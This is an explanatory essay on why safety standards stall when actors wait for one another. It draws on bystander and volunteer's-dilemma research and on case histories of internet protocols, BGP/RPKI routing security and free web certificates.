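# How safety standards form, or fail to form, when firms, governments and standards bodies wait for one another

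## Why everyone may wait for someone else to set a safety standard

A standard is a written specification of how to build, test or manage something, precise enough that someone can check a product or an organisation against it. Examples include the dimensions of a shipping container and a test for motorcycle helmets that fixes the height of the drop and the largest shock that may reach the head inside. "Take reasonable care" is not a standard, because two inspectors could disagree about whether a factory had done so. Many standards are voluntary, meaning no law requires anyone to follow them. A voluntary standard can still gain force if a buyer writes it into a contract, an insurer asks for it, or a court uses it to judge whether a company was negligent.

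Firms, governments and standards bodies all write standards, but each lacks trust, expertise or authority. Firms usually know their own products best, but outsiders have good reason to distrust a firm's rules for itself, since the easiest test to propose is one the firm already passes. Governments can compel firms to comply, but their officials seldom know a new technology as well as the engineers who build it. Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and the paired European organisations CEN and CENELEC, write standards by an agreed procedure. Rivals will often accept the resulting text when they would not accept one another's. But these bodies cannot make anyone comply, and many of the experts on their committees work for the firms concerned.

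A safety standard tends to need knowledge, trust and authority, and no one actor holds all three, so the actors can end up waiting for one another. The firms wait to hear what the regulator will accept, the regulator waits for the industry to settle on a practice that it can write into a rule, and the standards body waits for a member to propose the work. In a standards deadlock, several actors could set a needed standard, but none does because each waits for another. Internet engineers, stockbrokers, bankers and chemical manufacturers have all had to find a way past such waits, and the 2026 attempt to create a US standards body for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) is a recent effort to do the same. Useful questions about any such case are who waited for whom, what ended the wait, what made the others follow, and whether the standard then worked. A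 more basic question is why sensible people who want a standard would wait for someone else to supply it.

### Standards that connect and standards that protect

Whether firms wait for one another depends partly on what the standard is for. Some standards let products work together, such as those for the shape of a plug or the format of messages between computers. A firm that adopts one gains at once, because its product works with everybody else's, and it gains more as others join. Firms may fight bitterly over which version to adopt, but they don't need to be persuaded that having a standard is worthwhile. These standards also need little outside enforcement, because a device that departs from the format stops working and its owner soon notices.

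Whoever adopts a safety standard bears the burden of tests, delays and redesign, while much of the benefit goes to others, such as people who live downwind of a plant or share the road with a truck. Even competitors benefit, because an accident would hurt their reputations too. The benefit is also hard to show to a finance department, since it consists largely of things that don't happen. Departures from the standard are hard to see as well, because a firm can sell a badly tested product for years before anything goes wrong, if anything ever does. Internet routing shows how a safety standard can lag behind one that lets systems work together. Networks agreed early on how to tell each other which addresses they could reach, but took far longer to agree on how to check that such announcements were true.

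Connecting standards and safety standards sometimes overlap. A fire-hose coupling has to fit the next town's hydrants, and it also saves lives. A firm can also capture some of the benefit of safety if buyers can see which products are safe, which is one reason for certificates and labels. As a rough guide, though, long waits are more likely for safety standards, because a firm that delays one mostly hurts strangers, whereas delaying a connecting standard mostly hurts the firm itself.

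### What bystanders do

The best-known research on waiting for others comes from social psychology. It began after the *New York Times* reported in 1964 that at least 38 people had watched the killing of Kitty Genovese in New York and that none had tried to stop it. Later research found no evidence of so many idle witnesses, as the economist Kopányi-Peuker notes in *Yes, I'll do it* (2018), but the experiments that the report prompted do not depend on its accuracy.

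Darley and Latané (1968) proposed in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* that witnesses to an emergency might fail to help because there are many of them. A lone witness bears the whole duty to help, but when there are many, each feels less of it, expects less of the blame, and can assume that someone out of sight has already called the police. This weakening of each actor's sense of duty when others could act too is called diffusion of responsibility.

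To test the idea, Darley and Latané put New York University students, one at a time, in a small room with headphones and a microphone, and told them they would discuss the problems of college life with other students over an intercom. The experimenter said he would not be listening. Every other voice was a tape recording. The first speaker mentioned, with embarrassment, that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn he began to stammer, asked for help, choked and said he was going to die; the tape cut him off after 125 seconds. Only one microphone was live at a time, so the student could neither talk to the other listeners nor find out what they were doing. Darley and Latané varied how many other listeners the student believed there were, and measured how long the student took to leave the room and report the seizure, up to a limit of six minutes.

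| Other bystanders the student believed in | Students tested | Reported before the seizure speech ended | Average time to respond | Chance that at least one witness reports by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 1 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 4 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column uses Darley and Latané's formula. If each of n witnesses reports with probability P, at least one reports with probability 1 − (1 − P)^n. By the end of the speech, five witnesses who each have a 31% chance of acting give the victim about the same chance of help as one witness with an 85% chance, because the larger number of witnesses almost exactly offsets each one's lower willingness to act. But in this experiment, help came later when there were more witnesses. By 45 seconds, a victim with one witness had about an even chance of help, and a victim with five had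 none.

Two other observations from the same experiment apply well to committees and ministries. The students who did nothing were not indifferent, and many had trembling hands and asked anxiously whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still deciding whether to help when time ran out. The students who believed that others were listening also said afterwards that this had not affected what they did, although the table shows that it did, so people who wait for others may sincerely deny that they are waiting. The groups were small, with thirteen students at each end of the scale, but later researchers have replicated the basic effect many times.

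*Would I be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2020) studied real emergencies using 219 street surveillance recordings of public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. Assistants counted every bystander who tried to calm things down by making a soothing gesture, stepping between the parties, pulling an aggressor away or tending to someone hurt. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the conflicts, and each additional bystander multiplied the odds of help by 1.1.

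Philpot and his colleagues measured whether anyone helped, and they state that their data cannot show whether a given person is less likely to help in company than alone. Their finding therefore does not refute the seizure experiment. On average, fewer than four of the roughly sixteen bystanders at a scene intervened. The 90.9% figure should also be read with caution, because the cameras covered city centres full of bars, a calming hand gesture counted as help, and bystanders were not randomly assigned to larger and smaller crowds. The effect also depends on danger. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a meta-analysis in which the bystander effect disappears in violent or dangerous emergencies and can reverse.

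The most useful difference between the two settings may be that people on a street can see each other. The students could not, and Darley and Latané remarked that communication might have counteracted the diffusion of responsibility. For someone whom a safety standard would protect, it matters whether anyone in the group acts, and how soon. On the evidence of both studies, extra actors can easily make each individual more passive without making the group as a whole fail.

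### The volunteer's dilemma

In a volunteer's dilemma, one actor's effort is enough for everyone, but each prefers that another make it. The sociologist Diekmann (1985) showed in *Volunteer's Dilemma* that even calm, calculating actors can end up waiting for someone else to act.

Suppose there are N actors, and all of them receive a benefit U if at least one acts. Each actor who acts loses K, which is less than U, and so ends up with U − K whatever the others do. An actor who abstains gets the full U if somebody else acts, and nothing if nobody does. Acting is therefore better if all the others abstain, since U − K is more than zero, and abstaining is better if anybody else acts.

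The game has N tidy solutions, in each of which exactly one actor does the work and nobody wants to change course. The difficulty is that nothing in the game picks out who the one should be. If the actors are alike and cannot talk, the natural solution to look at is the one in which they all behave alike, each abstaining with the same probability q. Kwak, Lees and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations using Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, set out the derivation, which is short:

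1. Acting yields U − K for certain.
2. Abstaining yields U unless all the other N − 1 actors abstain too, which happens with probability q^(N−1). So it yields U × (1 − q^(N−1)) on average.
3. An actor will leave the matter to chance only if both choices are equally good. Setting them equal gives q^(N−1) = K/U.
4. Hence each actor abstains with probability q = (K/U)^(1/(N−1)).
5. Nobody acts when all N abstain, which has probability q^N = (K/U)^(N/(N−1)).

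Take a case where acting costs a fifth of what it brings each actor, so that K/U = 0.2.

| Number of actors | Each one acts with probability | Nobody acts | Two or more act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 64% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% | 58% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% | 51% |

As N grows, the chance that nobody acts rises towards K/U, the ratio of each actor's cost to its gain, but never exceeds it. Here that limit is 20%. If writing a standard cost each actor little compared with what it would gain, the volunteer's dilemma could explain an occasional failure but hardly a deadlock that lasts for years. With K/U at 0.8, however, three actors fail 72% of the time and ten actors fail 78% of the time. A long wait therefore suggests either that the volunteer's private costs are close to its private gains, which is plausible for safety, or that something other than the dilemma is causing the delay.

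As the last column shows, the same lack of coordination that sometimes produces no volunteer produces several about half the time or more. This matters for standards because a second standard that is incompatible with the first may be a problem of its own, whereas a second helper does little harm to a person lying in the street.

Actors also gain nothing on average by hoping that someone else will volunteer. Each ends up with U − K, the same as if it had volunteered, because its gains when someone else volunteers are offset by its losses when no one does. Diekmann concluded that the game has a definite rational solution only if the actors can communicate freely, because they can then agree on who volunteers.

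The formula partly predicts how people behave when they play this game for money in laboratories. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, tested groups of two to twelve and found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer at all, and the theory predicts the opposite. Kopányi-Peuker had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia play once each, for a benefit of €10 at a cost of either €5 or €8. Among groups of three, 67% had a volunteer at the lower cost and 41% at the higher. Every group of fifteen or more had one. In the group of about a hundred with the lower cost, 21% of players volunteered, while the formula predicts fewer than 1%. She had only one group of that size at each cost, so this is thin evidence about very large groups, but it agrees with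 the wider pattern. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), a theoretical paper on how voters gather information, also concludes that experiments support the predicted fall in individual volunteering but typically not the predicted fall in group success.

Large groups do better than expected at getting someone to help. In *The Volunteer’s Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, Campos-Mercade (2020) tested a timed version of the dilemma, in which a victim lost money until a bystander paid to stop the loss. Most lone bystanders paid at once. When there were two, most waited some seconds, and when there were four, they waited longer. Victims in larger groups still got help sooner. Campos-Mercade attributes this to differences between people. About 30% of his subjects never helped, and a larger group is less likely to consist only of such people.

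*Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) reports an experiment in which everyone in a group received $10 except one member. The others had 30 seconds to volunteer to give up either $1 or $4 to make up part of that member's loss, and only the first volunteer had to pay. Between 15% and 36% of subjects, depending on the treatment, volunteered at the first possible instant, which makes sense only for someone who prefers to be the one who helps. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo think such people can overcome the free-rider problem, except in tasks that need widespread participation, and help to explain Wikipedia and blood banks.

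A safety standard has to be written and then followed. Writing it resembles a volunteer's dilemma, since one good text can serve an entire industry. Compliance doesn't fit that model, because each firm has to bear its own costs and one firm's compliance cannot stand in for another's. Someone may therefore volunteer to write an excellent standard that nobody follows.

### From people to organisations

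All of these experiments tested individuals, most of them students deciding alone, whereas companies and ministries are groups. In *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*, Charness and Sutter (2012) reviewed the economic experiments and concluded that groups are more likely than individuals to choose as standard game theory predicts, and are less swayed by social considerations. They warn that decisions people make in isolation may be a poor guide to what groups decide.

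Bystander research offers two explanations for inaction, and they may not apply equally well to firms. A weakened sense of personal duty may be a poor explanation for how a board of directors behaves. The strategic calculation in Diekmann's game, where each player hopes someone else will volunteer, may describe a board better than it describes students. The people who rescue large groups in the laboratory because they like to volunteer may have no counterpart among firms. A proud chief engineer or a founder with a cause can play that role for a while, but eventually needs a committee to approve the budget.

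Kugler, Kausel and Kocher (2012), in *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?*, identify distrust as a barrier to cooperation, in addition to self-interest. Much of the work they reviewed uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. Groups defect more often than individuals because their members support each other in acting selfishly, expect the other group to be greedy, and do not have to answer individually for the choice. Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, in *Beyond the Group Mind*, found the same tendency across 130 comparisons. Talking helps groups cooperate, but less than it helps individuals, because groups have less trust in what the other side tells them. This is a problem for Diekmann's solution, which relied on free communication.

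Even so, the groups in these studies are mostly small teams that form for an afternoon, whereas firms in an industry deal with each other repeatedly, have reputations, and can sign contracts. Firms also differ in size, and the largest may gain so much from a standard that it will write one alone. Most importantly, firms can observe each other, unlike the participants in the seizure experiment, who sat in separate rooms. They read each other's announcements and hire each other's staff, so a firm can usually find out whether a rival is working on a standard. The seizure experiment alone therefore can't fully explain a long wait between organisations.

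Responsibility can also get lost inside an organisation, and an organisation where nobody is responsible for a risk is poorly placed to write a standard on it for others. Slaw's *AI and the Diffusion of Responsibility*, a March 2026 column in a Canadian online legal magazine, describes conversations with executives and lawyers about who answers for the risks of the AI tools their organisations use. The recurring answers were that there is a committee, that the IT department has cleared the tool, and that staff can be trusted. Some organisations were waiting for clearer direction from regulators before going further. The column reports one writer's impressions rather than survey results.

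### Five reasons for waiting

Safety standards can stall for different reasons, and each calls for a different remedy. The cases look alike from outside because in all of them there is no standard and everybody says there should be one. A conference, for example, does little for firms that already understand one another but do not want to pay for a standard.

An actor may hold back because it *believes that another will act*, just as a student may not fetch help because they assume somebody down the corridor already has. In this situation, each actor names another when asked who is handling the matter, and the one they name has no project, staff or date. A related mistake, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, occurs when everyone takes everyone else's calm as evidence that nothing is wrong. Both mistakes rest on a false belief, so information can correct them. Once somebody publishes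 a list of who is doing what, the gap becomes obvious and a named actor can take the job. If actors start work soon after they learn that nobody else is doing it, this false belief was what held them back.

*Free riding* means benefiting from a shared effort without contributing to it. A list of unstarted work won't stop it, because free riders already know that the work has not begun. A free rider praises the idea of a standard and asks to see the drafts, but provides no engineers or money. Campos-Mercade used timing to distinguish free riding from a weaker sense of duty. Someone who feels less responsible may not help, but has no particular reason to help late, while someone who hopes another person will act has a reason to wait. His subjects delayed helping, which is consistent with free riding.

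A remedy for free riding has to change the costs or benefits of acting. The parties can share the expense of drafting a standard, or a gatekeeper that controls access to something others need can make compliance a condition of access. Public credit helps when the sacrifice is small. In the experiment by Bergstrom and colleagues, naming the donor to the room raised the share of instant volunteers from 22% to 36% when helping cost $1, but only from 15% to 19% when it cost $4. Public credit is therefore unlikely to persuade a company to pay a large bill for safety testing.

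Deadlines also work to some extent. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes for one member to make an investment that benefited all. In about 84% of the groups someone invested, and in about two thirds of those the investment came in the last moments. So a deadline prompts action only if the parties believe in it. They are more likely to believe in it if a fallback rule, announced in advance, will apply should they produce no standard in time. A deadline that moves whenever people miss it may be worse than none. Marcus and Malen (2021) observe that even after a law has passed, organisations that wait long enough may be able to avoid complying with it in full.

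In an *assurance problem*, each actor would comply if it were sure the others would, and otherwise would not. Suppose two firms are considering an expensive safety test. If both adopt it, customers trust the whole industry and each firm gains 3. If neither does, each gets 0. If only one adopts it, that firm pays for the test without winning general trust and loses 2, while its rival picks up some of its customers and gains 1. Each firm should therefore adopt the test if it expects the other to, since 3 beats 1, and hold out if it doesn't, since 0 beats −2. Both outcomes are stable, but the firms are better off when both adopt. If the rival gained 4 instead of 1, holding out would be the better choice whatever the other firm did, and the problem would become free riding. Which problem the firms face thus depends on how much one can gain by holding out while the other complies.

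Firms in an assurance problem make conditional promises and often ask for a rule that binds everyone. Free riders have learned to talk this way too, so how firms behave after one of them moves is a better guide to which problem they face. In a volunteer's dilemma, the other firms relax once one has moved, but in an assurance problem each commitment makes it safer for the next firm to commit, so a few early signatures can lead many others to sign. Another test is to offer an agreement that includes inspections and takes effect only once every major firm has signed. A firm that only wanted assurance loses nothing by signing, while a free rider will usually object to the inspections. The remedy for an assurance problem is therefore a simultaneous commitment that the parties can verify. The findings on distrust between groups suggest that mutual expressions of goodwill will disappoint without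 verification.

Sometimes the wait comes from a dispute over whose standard wins. Everyone would rather have some standard than none, but each party wants its own. A firm whose method becomes the standard has nothing to redesign and gets a head start on its rivals. If a government's rules become the model, its exporters don't have to adapt. The signs of such a dispute are competing drafts from rival committees and months of meetings about definitions, scope and who takes the chair. Urging these parties to take responsibility is useless, since they are all trying to. They need a procedure for settling the matter, and often a convenor, who brings them together and sets the task and the date but doesn't write the standard. Drafters can also lower the stakes by specifying the result a product must achieve and letting each firm choose how to achieve it.

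Finally, the wait may rest on a *sound judgement* that knowledge is still too immature or that another actor is better placed. *Bystanders’ willingness to assist using automated external defibrillators during cardiac arrest* illustrates this. People were less willing to step in when they saw somebody competent among the bystanders, whether or not the place was crowded, and that can be sensible. Willingness also dropped as the task got harder, from running for help to fetching the defibrillator to using it. The presence of others made people less willing to do the first two tasks. Willingness to use the defibrillator was low with or without a crowd, presumably because people lacked training, so dispersing the crowd would have changed little.

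Actors who wait for good reasons can name the measurement that does not exist yet, are spending money to obtain it, and have set a date to reconsider. If they are deferring to someone better placed, that person or organization has agreed to do the job. Research, shared reports of accidents and near misses, or support for the actor who is to go first can help them. This is the most respectable of the five reasons to give in public, so actors with other motives will give it too. If a firm has called the science immature for five years and funded none of it, the firm probably has another reason for waiting.

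### The danger of standardising too early

Waiting can be reasonable, because an early standard can lock in bad practice. The people who write it can use only what they know at the time, and they tend to choose tests of whatever is easy to measure, which in a young field may have little to do with the danger. Suppliers then design test equipment to fit the standard, auditors train on it, and buyers copy its clauses into their contracts. Firms that hold a certificate have a reason to resist any change that would put it in doubt. If someone later shows that the prescribed test measures the wrong thing, replacing it may cost far more than writing it did. Meanwhile, a firm with a better method has to run its own test for safety and the official one for the certificate, and when money is tight it will drop its own, because nobody checks it.

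Passwords are a familiar example. In the early 2000s the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards and guidance, encouraged organisations to require mixtures of different types of characters and regular password changes. Many users responded with predictable variations on a single word. NIST reversed much of that advice in 2017, but the old rules remained in company policies and audit checklists for years.

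Delaying a standard until the science matures also carries risks. Accidents can happen before then, and practice hardens even without a standard. Each firm develops its own habits, builds its tools around them, and will later resist a common rule for the same reasons that certified firms resist a revision. Whether delaying or acting early is more dangerous depends on how hard the standard would be to change once people rely on it, and on how much harm its absence does in the meantime. Where both dangers are serious, standards bodies can work in stages. They can start with common definitions and a common form for reporting incidents, which do little damage if they are imperfect and produce the evidence that better tests require. Methods of measurement can follow. Pass marks, which are the hardest to get right and to change, can come last and carry an expiry date. A firm that sincerely thinks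 its field is too young for pass marks has no obvious reason to refuse common definitions, so asking for those first can reveal a good deal about why it is waiting.

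## Internet protocols: quick agreement on connection, slow agreement on security

One way to avoid standardising too early is to build and run a design before calling it a standard. The IETF, which writes most of the internet's technical standards, tries to work this way. Nearly every computer uses its protocols for moving data, which makes it an attractive model for a safety body, but some of its protocols for protecting that data went largely unused for years after engineers had agreed on the text.

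### How the IETF makes a standard

The IETF has no members, and anyone may take part. Most of the work happens in working groups, each with a charter that limits its subject and a chair who runs the discussion. A person who wants a standard starts by posting an Internet-Draft, a document with no official standing that lapses after six months unless somebody updates it. This makes it easy to go first, because an engineer needs no national delegation or vote to propose an idea, and a bad draft expires.

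Under *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a proposed update of the IETF's rules, a working group that thinks its draft is ready recommends it to the Internet Engineering Steering Group, the committee that approves all standards. The steering group invites comments from anyone during a last call, normally at least two weeks long, and then decides whether to approve the draft. An approved draft becomes a Proposed Standard. After at least six months it can become an Internet Standard, but only if two or more independent implementations work together and are widely and successfully used. The rule that practice must come first is strict only for Internet Standards, since a Proposed Standard usually requires no working software, although having some is a strong argument for approval.

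David Clark, one of the internet's early architects, told a 1992 meeting that the IETF rejected voting and believed in "rough consensus and running code". *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) illustrates rough consensus with a chair who must choose between two data formats. If she asks whether everyone is happy with format A, she gets a list of complaints, then a longer list about format B, and concludes that the group is deadlocked. If she asks instead whether anyone cannot live with format A, she hears mainly from people who see a real fault in it. The group must address the fault, but it doesn't have to satisfy the objector. Once the chair judges that the group has dealt with the objection on its merits, she can declare rough consensus over the objector's protest, and the objector can appeal. Chairs sometimes ask each side to hum, which lets them gauge support without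 counting votes.

This works fairly well for settling disputes over whose standard wins. A company can't block the work just by objecting, and it shouldn't be able to win by sending forty employees. But it depends a good deal on the chair, and Resnick wrote his document because he thought groups were drifting back toward voting.

### How TCP/IP beat the official standard

TCP/IP, the internet's most famous standard, did not come from the IETF's procedure. This pair of protocols splits data into packets and carries them across unlike networks. The ARPANET, the US Defense Department's research network, was running TCP/IP three years before the IETF's first meeting, which 21 people attended in January 1986.

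An international group of researchers had first tried to get a standard approved by committee. The group formed in 1972, agreed on a design in 1975 and submitted it to the telephone authorities' standards committee, which rejected it as too risky and untested. According to *OSI*, by the historian Andrew Russell in IEEE Spectrum, the group's chairman, Vint Cerf, was so discouraged that he resigned. He joined Robert Kahn at ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, where they could develop their protocols among contractors whom ARPA paid. Many of the others regrouped within ISO, which in 1977 began work on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a complete family of network standards.

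OSI won the backing of computer makers, telephone companies and governments. Outside the United States, almost every government actively opposed the internet protocols as a non-standard American technology, according to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015). But OSI's supporters wanted different things from it. Telephone engineers wanted a connection set up in advance, as for a phone call, while computer engineers wanted each packet routed independently. The committees included both designs, which made OSI larger and more complicated. IBM had its own network products to protect, and its delegates skilfully steered the other delegates' disputes. People even complained about the difference between "you will comply" and "you should comply". Russell concludes that the project ultimately failed because it was open to every interested party.

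While the argument continued, the Defense Department's ARPA paid universities and contractors, including Berkeley and MIT, to write TCP/IP software for the common operating systems, and then set a deadline for the switch. In *NCP/TCP transition plan*, Postel (1981) told every organisation with a computer on the ARPANET to begin converting by 1 January 1982 and to finish within a year, when the old protocol, NCP, would go out of service. In the meantime, relay machines that ran both protocols would pass messages between converted and unconverted computers. Postel's rough calculations assumed about 200 machines at the start of the transition and 250 at the end.

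In *NCP to TCP/IP Transition*, a message to a mailing list of internet historians, Cerf (2009) recalled spending almost five years getting the TCP/IP software written and much of it tested before he pushed for a compulsory switch from the old protocol, NCP. Any host that failed to change would drop off the network, and the operators turned NCP off twice during 1982 to show that the deadline was real. Andy Malis programmed the simple filter that enforced the final cutover by discarding NCP packets. In a message passed on by Fidelman (2013) in *the Jan 1 1983 cutover to TCP/IP on the ARPAnet*, he explained that he kept a list of hosts that had received extensions because they would miss the deadline.

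The free software mattered as much as the deadline. A company that wanted to build OSI products had to buy the standards from ISO on paper, one copy at a time, whereas TCP/IP came with popular versions of Unix. The number of computers on the TCP/IP internet rose from 235 in May 1982 to 56,000 in October 1988. History of Computer Communications' *The Department of Defense* attributes the growth up to the mid-1980s to continued government sponsorship rather than to market forces. By the time firms adopted TCP/IP voluntarily, the US government had paid for the design, the software and the first network worth joining.

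The same government then nearly abandoned its own protocols. In 1985 the National Research Council, which advises the government, recommended that the Defense Department adopt an OSI protocol alongside TCP and eventually move to OSI alone. The department accepted the advice. Officials from 19 federal organisations then wrote the Government OSI Profile (GOSIP), a purchasing specification that listed the parts of OSI that agencies should buy. The IETF's *Explaining the role of GOSIP*, by Cerf and Mills, dates the first version to August 1988 and its adoption as a federal standard to February 1989. From 15 August 1990, agencies had to specify GOSIP whenever they bought network products and services, according to NIST.

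Agencies had kept buying TCP/IP while officials prepared the mandate, because vendors had few OSI products to sell and buyers were confused by the range of OSI options. History of Computer Communications' *The NBS in Action* reports that in 1987 even the Corporation for Open Systems, which existed to test and promote OSI, chose TCP/IP for its own internal network, because its computer supplier did not yet support OSI. One of its researchers acknowledged to a trade magazine that the choice "may look bad."

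The federal government took a few years to drop its requirement that agencies specify GOSIP. In 1994 a federal panel concluded that no single family of protocols met all the government's needs and that agencies should choose for themselves (Federal Register, 1994). The panel also wanted the government to treat IETF standards as open, voluntary, international standards, according to slides NASA staff presented to the IETF. In May 1995 NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995) removed the requirement.

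The 1983 TCP/IP mandate worked because the Defense Department ran the network, could cut off anyone who didn't comply, and had already paid for software that worked. GOSIP, a mandate from the same government, failed. It was only a purchasing rule, agencies could seek waivers, and none lost its connection by ignoring it. The products it required were also scarce. Officials expected the mandate to create a market for them, but vendors had reason to wait for orders while buyers had reason to wait for products, which is close to an assurance problem. Meanwhile, TCP/IP was already available.

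Both mandates involved an underlying dispute over whose standard would win. Negotiation never really settled it. ARPA ended it because it had so much to gain from a standard that it was willing to produce one alone. Agreement on how to connect was quick only compared with agreement on security. About twenty years passed between the rejected proposal of 1975 and the mid-1990s, when TCP/IP had become the standard in practice around the world.

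### Routing: why networks were slow to check one another

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to each other which addresses they can reach. BGP by itself cannot check whether these announcements are true. A false announcement, whether deliberate or caused by an engineer's typing error, can hijack traffic meant for another network.

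1. The bank's network announces the block to its neighbours. They pass the announcement on, and within minutes networks around the world have a route to the bank.
2. An attacker's network announces 256 of the same addresses as its own.
3. Its neighbours, unless they filter what they hear, accept the announcement and pass it on in the same way.
4. Routers that know two routes prefer the one for the smaller block, however far away it leads. Traffic for those 256 addresses now flows to the attacker from almost everywhere.
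5. The attacker can throw the traffic away, so that the bank disappears from the internet, or copy it and send it on, or answer in the bank's place.

In 2018 attackers used this method against the addresses of Amazon's DNS service, which tells computers where to find websites, and stole cryptocurrency for about two hours, according to Ayuda.LA's *RPKI in Latin America*. States may also use it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, said in a 2024 statement that the US Defense and Justice Departments had disclosed that China Telecom misrouted American traffic at least six times.

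The older of the two main defences, route filtering, needs no cryptography. A provider lists the blocks that each customer holds and ignores anything else the customer announces, which stops the hijack at step 3. The newer defence is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI). The holder of a block publishes a signed record, called a Route Origin Authorisation, that names the network entitled to announce it. Other networks download these records and compare them with the announcements they receive. An announcement is valid if it matches a record, invalid if it contradicts one, and "not found" if no record exists for it. Networks that validate drop invalid announcements, so if the bank had published a record, the first network that checked would have dropped the attacker's claim.

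Each of these measures costs one party money or time and protects somebody else, at least in part.

| Measure | Who pays | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Signing a record | The holder of the addresses | The holder, but only where other networks check |
| Dropping invalid routes | The network that checks | Its own customers, and the rightful holders of the addresses |
| Filtering customers' announcements | The customers' provider | Mostly strangers on other networks |

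*Securing Indonesia's Internet* (2025), from APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, states that signed records give limited practical protection until other networks check them. Some invalid routes are honest mistakes by the rightful holder, and a network that drops them leaves its customers unable to reach a site that a less careful competitor still reaches. For years, holders had little reason to sign because few networks checked, and networks had little reason to check because few holders had signed. This resembles an assurance problem. Filtering one's own customers is closer to a free-rider problem, because a provider that neglects it saves the expense and is still protected by everyone else's filters.

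The IETF had published the framework for RPKI by 2012, so networks that had yet to adopt it were not waiting for a standard to be written. According to LACNIC, the registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, only 14.39% of routes for IPv4, the older type of internet address, had a valid record in 2019, and 51.14% did by 2025. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) put the share at 60.3% in early 2026, up about six points in a year, with 2.0% of routes invalid and no record found for the rest. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026) reports that a count by the network operator Hurricane Electric, which used a different method, reached 67.43% of announced blocks on 29 June 2026.

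These figures count signatures, not the networks that check them. The number of networks checking is harder to observe from outside and matters more for whether a hijack succeeds. IPinfo's *RPKI Adoption Is Accelerating* reports that the transit carrier Sparkle began rejecting invalid routes in February 2026, joining Deutsche Telekom, Bell Canada and others. When a large carrier does this, everyone who sends traffic through it has more reason to sign correctly, because a correct signature now protects its owner across a large part of the internet and a wrong one does immediate damage. *Routing Security Update* (Gorman, 2026), a presentation from the North American registry, lists "service provider requirements" alongside education and outreach as what the RPKI community credits for recent growth.

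Signing can spread very quickly once somebody decides to do it. Indonesia's coverage rose from 66.03% to 90.55% in three months of 2025, by APNIC's count, and China's rose from 4% to 81% in less than a year, according to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*. These jumps suggest that expense was not the main obstacle there. But Gouda, Fontugne and Testart found in *ru-RPKI-ready* that adoption remained uneven and that some important address holders faced significant barriers.

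US regulators tried to speed up adoption. In June 2024 all five FCC commissioners approved *Reporting on Border Gateway Protocol Risk Mitigation Progress; Secure Internet Routing* (2024), which proposed that broadband providers write plans for adopting RPKI. The largest providers (nine, by Madory's count in *Dissecting the FCC's Proposal to Improve BGP Security*) would also have to file their plans and report on progress. The FCC (2024) acknowledged twenty years of work by others on the problem but said that more was necessary. However, the proposal's legal basis was weak. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *FCC Proposes Secure Routing Plans for Providers* (2024) that the FCC based its claim of authority mainly on its recent decision to class broadband as a telecommunications service, and a federal appeals court threw out that decision in January 2025. No final rule appears to have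 followed. In November 2025 the FCC (2025) also withdrew a separate ruling and proposal on telecoms cybersecurity, calling the proposed requirements ineffective and citing its direct work with providers.

Coverage in North America rose anyway. According to Hermoso's *Asia Pacific RPKI Update*, coverage in the registry region that includes the United States rose by about ten percentage points in the year to February 2026, to 52.5%, but was still the lowest of the world's five regions, compared with 74.1% in Europe's. The threat of a rule may have helped, or the carriers may have acted on their own, but the figures don't show which.

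RPKI in this form checks only which network a route starts from, so an attacker can announce a false path that ends with the rightful holder's number, and the announcement will pass. The next remedy is a signed record in which a network lists the providers it uses, so that others can spot an impossible path. APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) found such records for about 0.5% of networks. The number grew enormously during 2025, after the European registry made the records easy to publish, but networks are more or less back to waiting for one another to sign records and check paths.

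### Web encryption: cheap certificates and nagging browsers

Encryption limits what a hijacker can do, because diverted traffic is hard to read or imitate. On the web, HTTPS encrypts the link between a browser and a website. A site that uses HTTPS needs a certificate, a statement signed by an organisation that browsers trust, to show that visitors have reached the real site, not a copy.

According to *10 Years of Let's Encrypt Certificates*, certificates used to be fairly expensive and irritating to install. The expense was trivial for a bank or a large shop, but the owner of a small site had to pay every year for something that mainly protected visitors, few of whom would notice if it was missing. Most of these owners went without HTTPS because it wasn't worth the money and trouble to them, not because they were waiting for someone else to act.

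Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates in 2015. The non-profit Internet Security Research Group runs the service, and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, was among its founding sponsors. When software on a website's server requests a certificate, Let's Encrypt replies with a value for the server to place at a particular address on the site, checks that it is there, and issues the certificate. Nobody has to fill in a form, and the software can renew the certificate by itself. The IETF later standardised the method as RFC 8555, so other issuers can use it too (APNIC, *Ten years of Let's Encrypt*, 2026). In terms of the volunteer's dilemma, one organisation did work that served millions of sites, and its sponsors paid for it.

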